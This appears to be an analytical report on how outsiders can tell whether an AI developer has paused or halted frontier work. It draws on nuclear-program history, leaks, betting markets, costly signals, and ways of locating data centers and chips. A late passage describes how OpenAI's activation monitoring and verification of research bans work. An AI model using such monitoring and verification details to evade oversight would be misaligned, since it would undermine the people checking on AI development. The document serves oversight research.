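Regular interviews would deal with self-selection more directly, because the interviewer chooses whom to ask. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a US agency regularly interview employees of leading developers, as officials do in nuclear security and aviation. In one of the paper's scenarios, worried employees could warn the government but do not know whom to contact.

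### When management is the source

An apparent leak may be a company announcement. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios, before any other news outlet, that it was slowing work on Astra. Jain spoke on the record to *The Wall Street Journal* about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Both stories were accurate, but they gave the company a chance to present bad test results as proof of its high standards. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share offerings at the time, as Axios noted, so the audience included investors.

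Official sources can also be careless. A spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", but OpenAI's written account shows that smaller training runs and other research had continued.

If a company would give a newspaper a story about its caution 60% of the time when planning a long stop and 50% of the time when planning a short delay, the story has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of a long stop. Careful checking by the newspaper doesn't change that ratio, because reporters can confirm that the work has slowed but not how long the company will keep it slow.

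Leaders may also let a plan leak to see how staff, investors or rivals react. When Altman talked to employees in September about a voluntary pause with competitors, he must have known that his words might reach the press. Even if such a plan is genuine when it leaks, leaders may drop it a week later because the reaction was bad. A leak that embarrasses the company, or that it struggles to answer, deserves more weight than one that a senior official is ready to comment on.

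### Leaks through betting

An insider can also reveal a secret by betting on it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was about to publish a one-sentence statement that AI could cause human extinction. Its signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. On 20 May a user of Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, opened a market on whether a prominent statement about AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders soon pushed the market's probability down from 50% to 10%.

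The user who had opened the market knew about the statement and bet on Yes. The center asked him to delete the market, and he sold his position. Another user, who had seen the text, the signatories and the release date, told two others on 23 May, and all three bet heavily. Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that other traders would keep selling to them cheaply. They also filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some traders that the high price was a joke.

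Several traders had known the answer for a week, but the market price had stayed far below their level of confidence. It was still only 59% on the morning of 30 May. A signatory who had been refreshing the web page then saw the statement appear and pushed the price to 92%, 24 minutes before the center announced it on Twitter. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that others had inside information, but he doubted the date and lost his bet against May.

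Hundreds of people had to know about the statement to sign it, whereas a decision to halt a program may involve only a few executives. Those executives also have little reason to bet. On Kalshi, 5,000 contracts at 10 cents would cost $500 and pay $5,000 if the bet won, which is small compared with the value of a senior employee's shares. Kalshi also forbids members to trade on important information that is not public, so an insider who did would risk a penalty as well as her job.

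If insiders obey the ban on trading, the price won't reflect what they know, so a flat price is no evidence that a company will continue its program. If a few break the ban, a sudden rise may signal a pause. Suppose the price jumps in 20% of the months before a pause and in 10% of other months. A jump would raise the forecast probability of a pause from 10% to 18%, while a month without one would lower it only to 9%.

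## How long have outsiders taken to notice that a program had stopped?

The detection lag is the time between when a program stops or restarts and when outsiders recognize that it has. In four well-documented nuclear cases, the lag ranged from about a year and a half to more than 12 years.

| Program | Stopped | Outsiders recognized it | Lag | How they found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | First half of 1942 | Britain by the end of 1943, the US in November 1944 | About 1.5 and 2.5 years | Decoded messages and spies, then captured papers |
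| South Africa | Late 1989 | March 1993 | 3.3 years | The president announced it |
| Iran | Fall 2003 | November 2007 | 4 years | New intelligence |
| Iraq | 1991 | 2003 to 2004 | 12 to 13 years | Invasion and search |

The table probably exaggerates the usual lag, because long delays helped to make these cases famous. Libya, for example, announced its own halt in 2003, so outsiders had nothing to discover. But the table could also understate the lag, because it can't include halts that nobody has found yet.

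### Germany from 1942

German physicists began studying uranium for the army in September 1939. In early 1942, with the war turning against Germany, the army wanted weapons it could use soon and handed the project to a civilian research council. By June, Albert Speer, the munitions minister, had accepted that trying to build a bomb was futile. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb program, only a study of nuclear power. The work cost an estimated 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Research continued until the defeat of 1945, so the 1942 decision was strictly a decision not to expand, but it removed the danger that the Allies feared.

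In the same month that Speer gave up on a bomb, the American physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence on the German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew.

The British had better information. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) recounts that decoded German messages revealed rockets, jets, submarines and four-engine bombers, but nothing about atomic weapons. It says that Britain had known for well over a year that there would be no German bomb when it told the Americans at the end of 1943. Other accounts say that Britain reached this conclusion in late 1943.

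Silence about a bomb project was informative because the codebreakers were finding evidence of so many other secret weapons. Suppose they had a 70% chance of finding traces of a large bomb project if one existed. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.3 (1/0.3) in favor of there being no such project, and would raise a 50% belief that there was none to 77%. With only a 10% chance of finding traces, the ratio would be 1.1 and the belief would rise only to 53%.

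American officials were slow to accept that Germany was not close to a bomb. According to Time, they had the facts about the feeble German effort but feared a deception. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, agreed with the British that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. He would not treat this as final until someone had accounted for reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was telling them that it *had been* in one. That November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing armies, concluded from captured papers and interviews that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves kept waiting for full confirmation until the spring of 1945.

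Groves had better grounds for preparing for a German bomb than for believing one was likely. If wrongly dismissing the threat would have been 50 times as harmful as wrongly fearing it, he needed to be 98% sure it wasn't real before he stopped preparing. But the uncertainty also helped to justify his own project, so he had little reason to resolve it quickly.

### What was the 1941 message worth?

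One early report did come from inside Germany, carried by Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who left Berlin in March 1941. He had memorized a message from Fritz Houtermans, a colleague whom the Gestapo had recently released from prison. According to Bederson (2005), in *Fritz Reiche and the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars*, Houtermans warned that the German government was serious about atomic bombs and that American scientists should hurry. He added that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, was among those trying to hinder it, but that they could not resist the pressure for much longer.

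Reiche delivered the message in Princeton to a group that included Hans Bethe, John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner. It seems to have had no significant effect on their thinking.

The witness scale used earlier for defectors gives the claim about Heisenberg a modest weight. Houtermans worked in a private laboratory and not for Heisenberg, which halves the starting value of 2 to 1. Sending the message put him in danger, which doubles it back to 2. The Independent adds that Germany was winning the war at the time, so nobody was yet preparing excuses for a defeat. There is no record or corroboration to count, so the weight stays at 2. An observer who had thought it 20% likely that Heisenberg was stalling should have raised that to 33%.

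The report that Heisenberg was stalling would barely have changed a forecast about the bomb. Suppose Germany had an 80% chance of failing to build one during the war if he was stalling, and a 60% chance if he was not. If the report raised the chance that he was stalling from 20% to 35%, the overall chance of failure would rise only from 64% to 67%. The rest of the message made a German bomb seem more likely, since it described a serious program and a delay that was about to end. A sensible observer in 1941 would have believed that the project existed, hoped that the delay was real, and hurried. The message could not have reported the army's withdrawal, which was still months away.

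Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg was stalling. In letters to The New York Review of Books, the writer Thomas Powers pointed out that Heisenberg had told some officials a bomb would need about two tons of uranium-235, though he had told a colleague in 1941 that a few kilograms would be enough. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein replied that Heisenberg had encouraged the regime to exploit nuclear energy and had never seriously estimated the amount before Hiroshima. In February 1942 Heisenberg lectured officials on the physics of the bomb (Heisenberg and Cassidy present the talk in translation), which would be odd if he was stalling. British officers secretly recorded the captured German scientists in 1945, and a later article in The New York Review of Books notes that, apart from one tentative remark, none of them gave moral objections as a reason for not building a bomb.

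Even if Houtermans was right about Heisenberg, the army had its own reasons to withdraw, so an observer who took the message as a sign that the program would stop would have been right mostly by luck.

### South Africa's late confession

South Africa's halt was much more complete. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and decided within months to give up the country's six finished bombs. Workers had dismantled them by mid-1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material in the autumn, without mentioning that some of it had been in bombs. De Klerk disclosed the weapons program to parliament on 24 March 1993.

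Outsiders had suspected South Africa of having a nuclear weapons program since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert. The government had never admitted to the program, so it could not announce the end without revealing that the program had existed. Until it did so in 1993, the best clue was that South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining was consistent with a halt, but a state hiding a few bombs could also have joined, since Iraq had run a secret weapons program while it was a member.

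After the announcement, inspectors went through the enrichment plant's operating records to see whether the declared uranium matched what the plant could have made. By September 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that the program had survived. Outsiders had failed for three years to establish that the program had stopped, but with the government's help they were able to check this in about six months.

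### Iraq and the estimate of 2002

Iraq's government repeatedly said that it had no banned weapons left, and few outsiders believed it. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential commission's report, traces how American judgments of the nuclear program changed.

| Date | US judgment | Main basis | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | No Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s | No sign of a coordinated program | Iraq was much closer |
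| 1994 | Iraq means to rebuild in secret but has not begun | Its deception of inspectors | Enrichment work had ended in 1991 |
| October 1997 | Iraq would need five to seven years, which may or may not have started | No firm evidence of rebuilding | It had not started |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding and will probably have a bomb within the decade | Aluminum tubes and other purchases | It was not rebuilding |

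The analysts were closer to the truth in 1997 than in 2002, so more time did not by itself lead them to notice that the program had stopped. The IAEA did better, reporting in October 1997 that it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of material for a bomb.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, covered germ weapons, chemical weapons and missiles as well as nuclear weapons. The claims about germ weapons came mainly from Curveball. The agencies also wrote that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had up to 500 tons of them. The commission found that the agencies got almost nothing right except that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range.

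Analysts had reason to suspect Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programs and obstructed inspectors, and only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop programs. But analysts came to presume that Iraq had weapons, and began to demand proof that it did not. According to Time's summary, the CIA later explained that it had believed Saddam was still hiding weapons because he had lied about them before. The CIA's review, quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), concluded that by the end of 1995 most of what Iraq was saying was true.

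The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggested that the analysts had also failed to track how Iraq's pre-1991 stocks were deteriorating, possibly because they assumed that production would keep growing whatever inspectors did.

### A theory that nothing could disprove

The aluminum tubes show how the presumption worked. Most agencies thought Iraq had bought them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The commission complained that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved."

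The evidence does not make such a theory more likely. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that Iraq has hidden weapons by that observation's likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an analyst starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and inspectors then search ten sites and find nothing. If Iraq has no weapons, an empty search is certain. The effect of the ten searches depends on how likely each one was to fail if the weapons exist. (The numbers are invented, and the searches are independent.)

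| How well Iraq hides weapons | Chance that a search fails if they exist | Ratio per empty search | Belief after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | 60% | 0.6 | 2% |
| Very well | 95% | 0.95 | 71% |
| Perfectly | 100% | 1 | 80% |

An analyst who believes any weapons would be perfectly hidden can stay 80% confident that they exist through any number of empty searches, but he cannot become more confident. For an empty search to be evidence of weapons, the ratio would have to be above 1, which would require a chance above 100% that the search would miss them. His 80% rests entirely on what he believed before the searches, so he should not describe them as support.

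The same limit applies to any set of observations. Under any theory, the chances of all the possible results of a test must add up to 100%, so if one result is more likely under a theory than under its rival, another must be less likely. If every result is equally likely under both theories, the ratio is 1 each time, however many results come in.

Analysts gave weight to Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets and set aside how closely the tubes matched the rockets Iraq had declared. The statement was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1, because Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The close match could be much stronger evidence. If it had a 90% chance of occurring with rocket tubes and a 10% chance with centrifuge tubes, it would lower a 50% belief that the tubes were for centrifuges to 10%.

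### How the 2007 estimate on Iran changed course

The same agencies still had their 2002 failure in mind when they had to judge whether Iran had stopped its program. In May 2005, about 18 months after the halt they later identified, they had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

According to Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates these estimates, began a new one in late 2006. By early June 2007 it had a draft that essentially repeated the 2005 view and needed only the agency heads' approval. Then new information began to arrive, and the council stopped the process to check whether the information was reliable.

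The government has not published that information. Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* (2007) says the evidence included Iranian drawings obtained in 2004 and intercepted calls between military commanders. Goodman and Bowen list other sources that people guessed at the time, including defectors, satellite images and notes in which officers complained that the program had ended.

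The team reassessed the old and new evidence against each other. Rules adopted after the Iraq failure required each agency that had collected information to submit a formal assessment of its sources. Analysts checked repeatedly whether Iran had planted the material. They wrote an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the material might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities, and a separate staff reviewed the draft. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, spent several afternoons challenging two of the lead officials to prove their case. The finished estimate had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes.

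Much depended on the check for deception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States had a 20% chance of overhearing officers complain about a halt if Iran had halted. If Iran was continuing and had a 2% chance of staging such calls, the likelihood ratio is 10, and overhearing them raises a 20% belief in a halt to 71%. If the chance of staged calls was 10%, the ratio is only 2 and the belief rises to 33%.

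A British official quoted by the Heritage Foundation suspected that the Iranians knew their phones were tapped and were lying. But such a deception would have undermined Iran's own position, because the calls implied that it had run a weapons program until 2003. Its government denied this, and denied it again when the estimate came out.

### High confidence about 2003, less about 2007

The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 27 November 2007. Its main judgments were not equally firm:

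| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire program | Only moderate, for the Energy Department and the council |
| Iran had not restarted by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |

These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities, but a forecaster has to turn them into probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Iran halted its program in 2003, and a halted program has a 5% chance of restarting each year. The chance that the program stopped in 2003 and was still stopped in 2007 is then 90% × 0.95^4, or 73%. Even with good evidence about 2003, a forecaster should be less confident that the program was still halted in 2007, because only newer evidence can rule out a restart.

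The agencies also admitted they could not tell whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely or had already set deadlines or criteria for restarting. If it had, the halt was a pause. Goodman and Bowen thought "suspension" would have been a better word.

### The footnote and the headlines

The footnote defined Iran's "program" as designing and building a weapon and secretly converting and enriching uranium. It excluded declared enrichment, the main target of UN sanctions.

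This mattered because enriching enough uranium would take Iran longer than designing a bomb. The agencies still thought that Iran could probably have enough for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, much as they had in 2005, so readers should have changed their estimate of how soon Iran could have a bomb very little. The Heritage Foundation objected that the enrichment plant at Natanz had been secret until 2002, and that the definition excluded it only because others had exposed it.

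The authors had written for officials who knew all this. The agencies' heads had decided not to publish, and their new rules required them to draw attention to any changed judgment, so they put the halt first. President Bush then chose to release the main judgments, partly because he expected a leak. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, also feared accusations of a cover-up, since the 2005 view was already public. By then Hadley felt unable to rewrite the judgments, because Congress could compare the two versions.

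The key judgments of the US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear program came out on 3 December 2007. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, began his briefing with Iran's past secret weapons program, but reporters asked why the government had been wrong for two years. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a great victory, and Bush saw support for new sanctions fade in Europe, Russia and China. In February 2008 the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told senators that he would now describe the program differently. Treverton agrees that the summary should have begun with a prominent warning about what it did not cover.

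### Did the critics have a point?

Many critics thought that Iran could easily reverse the halt. Iran had suspended enrichment and then resumed it, and the Heritage Foundation argued that it might have restarted weapons work in the same way. The agencies had already said that even a decision to give up the bomb was "inherently reversible," so the critics were mainly objecting to the emphasis. Heritage also suggested that Iran might have stopped because it already had a suitable design. Because a program that has finished one stage can look much like one that has given up, observers who find an abandoned office should ask which has happened.

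The reason Iran halted was harder to settle. The agencies said it was mainly international scrutiny and pressure after others exposed Iran's secret work. Critics, including Henry Kissinger, pointed to the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Goodman and Bowen add that the fall of Saddam Hussein removed an enemy that was one reason Iran had sought the bomb, while Europe and Japan were making trade and investment depend on Iran's cooperation. All of this happened at about the same time, so we can't tell from the date of the halt which events caused it.

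Motive affects how long a halt will last. If Iran had stopped for fear of invasion, it had less reason to hold back once American forces were tied up fighting in Iraq. If it had stopped for fear of exposure, continued inspections could still restrain it. But a mistake about Iran's motive would not disprove that the program had stopped.

One criticism was that the agencies had taken four years to notice the halt and might take as long to notice a restart. The council was unsure that it would detect one quickly. The agencies had spent part of the four years gaining new sources, which could have shortened the next delay if they lasted. But agencies can also lose sources, and one American intelligence source told reporters that the CIA had lost several of its best ones in Iran in 2004.

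Much of the disagreement was about what happened after 2003. Israel's defense minister said that Iran might have halted that year but had since continued its program. The exile group that had exposed Natanz also accepted the 2003 halt but claimed that weapons work had resumed at other sites in 2004.

### What later evidence showed

US intelligence officials repeated the main findings until at least early 2012, and Treverton reports that new information tended to confirm them. Repetition by the same agencies is weak support because they may have used the same sources each time.

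The IAEA's December 2015 assessment was more independent, although it used information from member states as well as its own inspections. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterward, but it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, which counts against the idea that Iran stopped because it had a finished design.

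In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's nuclear weapons program from a warehouse in Tehran. The papers described a plan to build five warheads and discussions in 2003 about how to continue some of the work after the main effort closed. Some analysts who studied them described the 2003 change as a reorganization and reduction rather than a halt.

The agencies were therefore right that the organized program had stopped in 2003, and the Energy Department and the council were right to doubt that all the work had stopped. The estimate was less useful for judging the danger, because Iran kept developing uranium enrichment, which the footnote left out. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. As late as March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the US director of national intelligence testified that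 Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003.

### How many programs have already stopped?

A forecaster can use the detection lag to estimate the chance that a program has already stopped without anyone noticing. Suppose programs halt at 2.5% a year, the nuclear rate without defeats in war, and outsiders always take four years to find out. Any program that halted in the past four years still appears to be running, so the chance that a given one has already stopped is

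1 − 0.975^4 = 10%

If outsiders take two years to notice a stop, the chance that the program has already stopped in secret is 5%, which matches the estimate of the observer in the first example. If they take 12 years, as they did with Iraq, the chance is 26%.

The AI pauses of 2026 had much shorter lags. OpenAI took 29 days to disclose its summer pause and 22 to disclose its October restart. At the same halt rate, a one-month lag would leave only a 0.2% chance of an unnoticed halt. But OpenAI chose to disclose these changes. The lag could be much longer for a developer that wanted rivals or investors to think it was still going, just as South Africa's lasted until its president decided to disclose the halt.

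The same calculation applies to restarts. If the yearly chance of a restart is 5%, as before, and outsiders take four years to notice one, a halt that everyone still believes in has a 19% chance of having already ended.

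## Which statements, actions and physical traces are hard to fake?

A developer that means to continue can still announce a stop, so the most useful evidence is whatever such a developer could not produce, or would lose too much by producing.

### What a signal has to cost

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make with almost nothing to lose, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that an actor would lose too much by taking if it did not mean to stop.

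Suppose regulators will drop an investigation of any AI company that convinces them it is stopping its largest project, and that ending the investigation is worth $2 billion to the company. Company A intends to stop and company B intends to continue.

| Action | Cost to A | Cost to B | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a stop | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Give $1 billion to safety research | $1 billion | $1 billion | Both |
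| Leave the project's chips idle for six months | $1 billion | $5 billion | Only A |

By leaving its chips idle, A loses only what it could have earned by using them for something else, while B also loses half a year of progress on a project it still wants. To be informative, a signal has to hurt a bluffer more than an honest company. The donation is expensive but doesn't help the regulators distinguish the two companies, because it costs both the same and both would gain by paying.

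To be hard to fake, an action must also cost a bluffer more than the bluffer would gain from being believed. If having the investigation dropped were worth $6 billion to B, B would leave its chips idle too, and the regulators would learn nothing from the idle chips.

An actor can make a signal hard to fake by spending money it can't recover or by limiting its own future choices. The law can make even a plain statement harder to fake by punishing false ones. Chief executives of American public companies, for example, must personally certify their financial reports and can face criminal penalties for a false certificate. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a similar rule for AI companies under a treaty. Five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that no banned research was active or planned. He expects this to be cheap, but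 useless against a highly competent violator.

### Signals and indices

Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) traces the modern distinction between signals and indices to a 1970 book by Jervis, a political scientist. In Jervis's account, an actor can send signals "on the cheap", while indices are too costly to fake or too much a part of how the actor works. Snyder equates the pair with cheap talk and costly signals, but the match is loose because an actor sends a signal for others to read, while an index may not be a message at all. For example, a data center's chips give off heat whether or not anyone is watching.

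An index can lose its value once the actor knows that someone is watching it. A company that wanted to fake a halt could shut down a well-known site and move the work elsewhere.

Observers also need a theory that connects the index to the intention. For example, some people believe that leaders start wars to distract the public from trouble at home. They will read riots in a rival country as a warning of aggression, while people who reject the theory will ignore the riots.

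### What leaders and intelligence agencies really used

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examined which indicators governments relied on to judge an adversary's intentions. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: the Carter administration and the Soviet Union, the second Reagan administration and the Soviet Union, and Britain and Nazi Germany. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, and intelligence agencies relied mostly on military capabilities. Neither group consistently followed the theory of costly signals.

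Ronald Reagan responded to some Soviet actions that required sacrifice, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan that began in 1988. But he also repeatedly cited his impressions of Mikhail Gorbachev from four summit meetings. He was impressed that people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, though this required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. Neville Chamberlain and other British officials likewise drew on Hitler's private assurances.

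Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet actions and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the withdrawal nor a missile treaty on American terms meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. An observer like him considers every concession about equally likely whether or not a state is still aggressive (a likelihood ratio of about 1), however much the state gives up.

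The agencies' habit of counting weapons also had problems. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. American estimates of Soviet forces sometimes relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions, and analysts then inferred those intentions from the estimates.

Yarhi-Milo did not test which indicators were accurate, and all three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Still, people who watch AI companies may have the same two habits. A reporter who has spent an hour with a chief executive may trust their impression of that person too much, and an analyst with good data on chips may treat chips as a measure of intentions.

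### Ranking the evidence about an AI developer

The table ranks six kinds of evidence that a developer will halt within a year, from weakest to strongest. The percentages are guesses.

| Evidence | Who would do it without meaning to stop | Chance if a halt is coming | Chance if not | Ratio | A 5% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for slowing if others do | A company that expects others to refuse | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 5.8% |
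| Conditional promise to stop | A company that will judge the condition itself | 60% | 45% | 1.3 | 6.6% |
| Published delay | A company with a fault to fix, or one seeking credit for caution | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Staff moved elsewhere | A company with a security crisis | 50% | 25% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Large run left idle for three months | A company short of chips, or waiting for better safeguards | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
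| Chip orders canceled and not replaced | A company short of money or customers | 25% | 5% | 5 | 21% |

As with the July petition, a company can support slowing down if others do and have no plan to stop alone. In June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post that called for a global pause in AI development. The same month it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, Axios reports. It also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. When Sam Altman called for common safety standards in August, he added that OpenAI was still committed to making advanced AI widely available, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

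AI executives sometimes take a risk by warning about the technology. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report cited by Axios. His persistence is some evidence that he means them, but annoying a few investors is a much smaller sacrifice than canceling a model.

A company's conditional promise to stop is weak evidence that it will, because the company can set the condition at a danger level it never expects to reach, or rewrite the promise when it gets close. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February. Such a promise would be much stronger evidence if an outside body decided when the condition was met and the company faced a heavy penalty for ignoring it.

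OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The cost was probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much the standards delayed the work.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety that summer. But reassigned engineers can return to their old project within days. Dismissing them would be a stronger signal of a halt, because rivals would hire them and the company could not easily get them back.

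A developer that puts a large run on hold gives up less if it uses the chips for other work in the meantime. OpenAI had moved much of the computing power from its restricted models to others in August, so keeping its largest planned run on hold probably meant giving up less than the size of the run suggests. Idle chips would be much better evidence than a run that has not started.

A canceled chip order can be weaker evidence than the table suggests, depending on the contract's terms. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Leaving those chips idle for three months would waste $3.75 billion. Canceling would cost no more than that in fees, and Anthropic could use the chips until the notice ran out, so canceling would be cheaper than leaving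 them idle.

Most companies that halted would probably keep their chips and sell more of their existing products. If only 25% of them would cancel chip orders, compared with 5% of companies that didn't halt, the absence of a cancellation has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.95, or 0.79, and lowers a 5% forecast of a halt only to 4%.

### Spending that points the other way

Anthropic has other contracts that it cannot leave so easily. Its September prospectus, as CNA reports, described at least $518 billion of spending on infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The fixed part consists mainly of four commitments:

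- $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom
- $111.1 billion to Google
- $110 billion to Amazon
- $31.4 billion to Microsoft

By November the disclosed total had reached $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Executives who expected to stop developing advanced AI within a year would be unlikely to sign such contracts. After stopping, the company would still owe the fixed payments but could lose the income it needs to make them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the equipment. That is more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. If 20% of developers close to a halt would take on such commitments, compared with 60% of the others,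 the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and a 5% forecast of a halt would fall to 1.7%.

The commitments are much less useful for predicting a pause. Anthropic postponed its next flagship model five weeks after the announcement of a $63 billion deal to lease more equipment.

OpenAI's spending on monitoring is also real, but it mainly shows how the company plans to continue. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, so every 100 chips running a monitored model require about 20 more. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

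Suppose 60% of careful developers that mean to continue would pay for such monitoring, compared with 10% of careless ones. Developers about to halt have little reason to build an expensive system for running a project safely, so suppose 30% of them would pay. A careful developer that means to continue is then six times as likely to pay as a careless one. If half the continuing developers are careful, 35% of them would pay overall. The ratio for a halt is therefore 30/35, or 0.86, and seeing the monitoring lowers a 5% forecast of a halt to 4.3%.

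### Finding a data center

Contracts show what a company has agreed to pay for, but to check whether chips are running, an outsider must first find them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) estimates how hard this is for data centers of different sizes. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | If the owner isn't hiding it | If the owner is hiding it |
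|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large plant | Outsiders can find it | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Satellites can mostly find it | Outsiders can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-meter container | Nothing distinctive to see | Nothing distinctive to see |

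Satellites can find a 10,000-chip data center because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. If every such data center has a cooling tower, seeing one on a small building is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 33. But hidden data centers are rare. If one small building in 100,000 held such a data center, seeing a tower would raise the chance only to about one in 3,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellites as a first filter, to be followed by other checks.

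The 10-megawatt limit is based on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research.

Electricity records can help identify a data center, because it draws power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and getting the records usually requires a utility's cooperation. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 known data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A team inspecting ten sites a week would need about two years to visit 1,000 and 38 years to visit 20,000.

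Researchers can also use sales records to track advanced AI chips. They have counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each, though there is no sign that anyone has gathered them like this.

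### How few chips research needs

Even a perfect search for large data centers would miss much of the research. Scher's June 2026 paper cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that about half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

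Larger experiments are easier to notice. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the most capable systems need more computing power to test those ideas. The work also requires rare skills. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for a treaty organization to interview the most important ones.

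He lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, though five of them help with compliance and are not verification in the usual sense. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. For companies that accept monitoring, he favors automated review of their code and of what their models are doing. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. A company that said it had stopped the research would have trouble explaining a much better model, although it could avoid this by keeping the model secret.

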